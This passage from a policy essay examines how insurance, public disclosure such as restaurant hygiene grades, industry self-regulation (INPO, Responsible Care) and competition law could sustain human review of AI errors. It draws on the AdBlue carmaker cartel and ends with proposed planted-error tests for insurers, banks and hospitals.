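Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reports that general liability forms began excluding generative AI in January 2026. Over 2025 and 2026, other insurers introduced cover specifically for AI, with eight-figure limits for each organisation. A hospital with large reserves has more reason to check its AI if its ordinary policy no longer covers the AI's errors. A start-up with few assets gains little extra reason to do so, and the people it harms may receive no compensation.

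Bauer proposes using insurance to certify that a firm's staff have kept enough skill to catch the AI's errors. Clients can't judge this from the finished work, since a fluent report may come entirely from the AI. A firm could promise to pay whenever an error gets through. This promise costs a firm less if its staff are practised, so offering it is evidence of their skill.

Suppose the AI fails in 10% of jobs. Practised staff fix 80% of the failures, unpractised staff fix 20%, and clients can prove half of the remaining failures. A promise to pay $10,000 for each proven failure costs a firm with practised staff an average of $100 a job (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000) and a firm with unpractised staff $400. If clients will pay $300 more for a job with the promise, only the firm with practised staff gains by making it.

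If an insurer covers the whole promise without examining either firm, and charges both the average cost of $250, both firms gain $50 by making the promise, so clients learn nothing from it. To make the promise informative again, the insurer has to examine each firm's training logs, staffing rosters and drills in handling errors, then price its cover accordingly.

Bauer proves a general version of this result. The range of contract values over which one certificate can separate the two kinds of firm depends on

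*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's capacity, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up and *q* is the precision of its audit, from 0 to 1. If the insurer doesn't audit, *q* is zero and extra insurance adds nothing to the range. With *W* at 1.2, *K* at 1.8 and a mark-up of 25%, a perfect audit nearly triples the total, from 1.2 to 3.45. These are illustrative values, not estimates from real insurers.

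The proposal has limits even in theory. If clients learn the results of the insurer's audit, they no longer need the firm's promise. And as the AI improves, practised staff have less of an advantage over unpractised ones, so only the largest contracts still justify the fixed cost of certification. Insurance changes what the promise costs but not how much the staff's skill matters, so it can't solve this second problem.

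### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before it made them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a card with their hygiene grade, and inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998.

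Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched hygiene inspections to sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than they would have with a B. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.

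The scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They estimated that the cards reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified later debates about adopting such grades and found that officials or commentators cited this estimate in 61% of them.

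Ho and colleagues found that the illness result did not hold up. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before the grades began, and illness was already falling from a 1994 peak. Jin and Leslie's data missed that peak because it began in 1995. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found almost identical apparent effects.

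Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* responds to that reply with two earlier years of data and finds no sign of an effect on hospital admissions. The critics' argument is stronger, because an outbreak that was already fading explains the fall in neighbouring counties more simply than a spillover does.

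Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on revenue and scores, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. The revenue finding matters most for competition because it indicates that customers act on a safeguard once they can see it. But without the illness result, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, which also gives reason for caution.

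A supervisor could publish the share of planted errors that each insurer's reviewers caught. The review in the insurance example would then pay for itself again if a good result attracted or kept more than one customer in 20. People would have to see the result where they choose a policy, such as on a price comparison site, just as diners see the card before they sit down.

### Nuclear plants that answered for each other

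After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at all their reactors. They recognised that each company's actions affected all the others, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Teams of INPO staff and employees from other power companies review every American reactor about every two years, and chief executives receive the criticism in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The executives also attend a closed session each year where INPO ranks their plants from best to worst. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that industry leaders came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". A nuclear consultant told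 E&E News that INPO's scrutiny goes "well beyond what the NRC does".

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had no legal authority over the companies that ran nuclear plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could inspect plants and impose civil penalties, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

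Plants may also have faced financial pressure. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect made nuclear plants insure each other against a large accident. He adds that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO. If so, a plant that ignored the inspectors risked its insurance as well as embarrassment.

In his 1994 book on INPO, Joseph Rees judged the organization highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to measure how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no similar American plants for comparison, and because federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. INPO's former head, Jim Ellis, has called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

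INPO is also weaker evidence about competing firms than its reputation suggests, because regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper one, whereas an insurer that spends more on reviewing claims could lose them.

### Chemical companies that marked their own work

The chemical industry faced a similar threat to its reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable view of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Few Americans distinguished one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt.

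The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

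King and Lenox examined toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size making similar products. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half, so many members were probably getting cleaner, but there was no sign that Responsible Care was the reason.

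The scheme would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found it unusually hard to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted a company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, local pressure on a New Jersey plant might persuade the company to join but wouldn't directly make the company's Louisiana plant cleaner.

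They still found no reduction in pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%. These results don't cover the scheme's later form. In 2002 the association told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

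A shared reputation isn't enough for self-regulation to work, since both industries had one. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the main obstacles, and a calculation shows why it is so hard to avoid. Suppose a $1 million improvement at one plant prevents $18 million in reputational damage that would have been divided equally among the industry's companies. With 180 companies, roughly the membership of the chemical association, the plant's owner saves $100,000. With 27, the number of members in the NRC's account of INPO, the owner saves about $667,000. The owner loses money on the improvement either way, so even a small group needs some way to pressure its members.

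INPO had that pressure because experts inspected the plants and a regulator could act on what they found. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" such as a regulator or an independent certifier. The nuclear industry also had fewer members and less competition, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most. When a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

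### Carmakers that agreed to clean less

Competitors who meet to discuss safeguards can also agree to weaken them. From 2009 to 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their diesel cars' tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. A large tank takes up luggage space, but a small one needs refilling more often or makes the car use less fluid and pollute more. The companies wanted the tank to last until the car's annual service.

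Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, estimate that the average tank in their data held 16 litres and needed another 13 for the car to meet the European emissions limit. At €42 a litre, the extra capacity would have cost about €546 per car. Buyers would also have paid €231 to avoid losing the luggage space. In road tests, more than 70% of diesel cars broke the limit.

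A carmaker that wants to save money on pollution control would rather its rivals didn't do the same, so that it can sell cheaper cars with bigger boots than theirs. In the researchers' model, an agreement to pollute together makes sense only if it lowers each company's expected penalty. Suppose a carmaker could gain €200 million by cheating alone but would expect €250 million in penalties. If its rivals cheat too, it takes fewer customers from them and gains only €100 million, but cheating becomes profitable if the expected penalty falls to €50 million.

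Alé-Chilet and colleagues give several reasons why the penalty might fall when companies break the rule together. The public may blame each company less. A company that is itself cheating is less likely to report a rival. An inspector has no honest competitor's large tank to compare with the small ones. Governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry that employs many people. The researchers estimate that coordination lowered the group's expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million.

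The agreement made society between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion worse off, because the harm from pollution outweighed the gains to carmakers and their customers. In one of the researchers' scenarios, the whole industry would have met the emissions limit if the three groups had acted independently. In another, carmakers would have exceeded the limit even without the agreement, which increased the excess. In both, cars would have been cleaner if the groups had competed.

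The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Alé-Chilet and colleagues put the fine at €2.7 billion and judge it large enough to make up for the harm. The sum DW reports is below even their lowest estimate of that harm.

A group of deployers could make the same bargain over human review. If one insurer drops its reviewers, a supervisor can see that the insurer catches fewer errors than its rivals, who have reason to point this out. If all the insurers agree that ten seconds of review per file is standard practice, none stands out and each can claim to follow industry norms.

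### What competitors may agree on

A letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) explains why competition officials chose not to pursue a good deal of the carmakers' joint engineering work. For example, the companies had written common quality requirements for parts of the exhaust system. Officials did not object to these because they set a minimum that each company could exceed and did not appear to limit how well the system cleaned the exhaust. The companies could also standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, since this let every car use the same bottles and pumps.

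The legal line therefore falls between agreeing on a minimum standard and agreeing on a maximum. The carmakers broke the law by agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the rules required, even though cleaner exhaust was technically possible. Ashurst, a law firm, describes this as an agreement not to exploit the technology's full potential.

The Commission set out the distinction more generally in its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* explains that an agreement to go no further than the legal minimum will usually count as a restriction of competition by its nature. So will an agreement to pass the cost of a new standard on to customers, because each company has to decide for itself what to charge.

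The guidelines also describe joint sustainability standards that are unlikely to raise competition concerns. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists six conditions for such standards. Companies must develop the standard openly and be free to stay out of it. Those that join must be free to do more than it requires, and must not exchange commercially sensitive information. The standard must apply to everyone without discrimination, with some way of monitoring compliance. Finally, it must not raise prices significantly unless the participants' combined market share is 20% or less.

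A voluntary standard can still bind the companies that join it. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a Standard for Sustainability Guidance* (2023) notes that an agreement can meet the European Commission's conditions even if it sets a binding minimum. But the Commission wrote those conditions for sustainability, so insurers and hospitals can't assume that a joint standard for AI oversight would qualify. King and Lenox observe that US antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can penalise members that break a collective agreement, which is another reason to leave the penalties to a regulator.

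### What hospitals and banks could adopt

A group of insurers could agree that their reviewers must catch at least 80% of planted errors. This target would measure results, which Responsible Care's codes did not, and any insurer could aim higher. An independent body would plant the errors so that no insurer saw another's files, and it would report failures to the supervisor. Each insurer would decide how to reach the target and what to charge.

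The cost could easily be small enough to satisfy the condition on prices. If a review costs $3 and the average policyholder makes one claim every five years, the standard adds 60 cents a year per policyholder to the insurer's costs, or about 0.1% of a $500 premium.

As in the nuclear industry, a failure at one bank can hurt the others, and supervisors already have the power to inspect banks and restrict what they do. Supervisors could test whether staff notice planted errors in loan decisions made by AI. But banks compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, so a voluntary scheme would be harder to sustain. A bank that found the standard expensive could leave without penalty unless its supervisor made the standard compulsory or its insurer raised its premium for leaving.

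American hospitals have begun to develop common standards. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to train staff, monitor AI tools after adopting them and report safety problems confidentially. The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI scheme recognises radiology practices that attest to having suitable controls, such as a list of the AI tools they use and a process for monitoring them.

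Both schemes mostly describe how a hospital should organise its oversight, much as Responsible Care described how firms should manage pollution. A hospital can set up every recommended committee and its radiologists can still miss the software's errors. The college also runs a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. This can identify software that often disagrees with radiologists, but not a tumour that both missed.

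If hospitals' radiologists agreed to be tested with planted scans, the Joint Commission could make a minimum catch rate a condition of accreditation. Hospitals would take that requirement seriously because accreditation is one of the main ways they qualify for Medicare payment.
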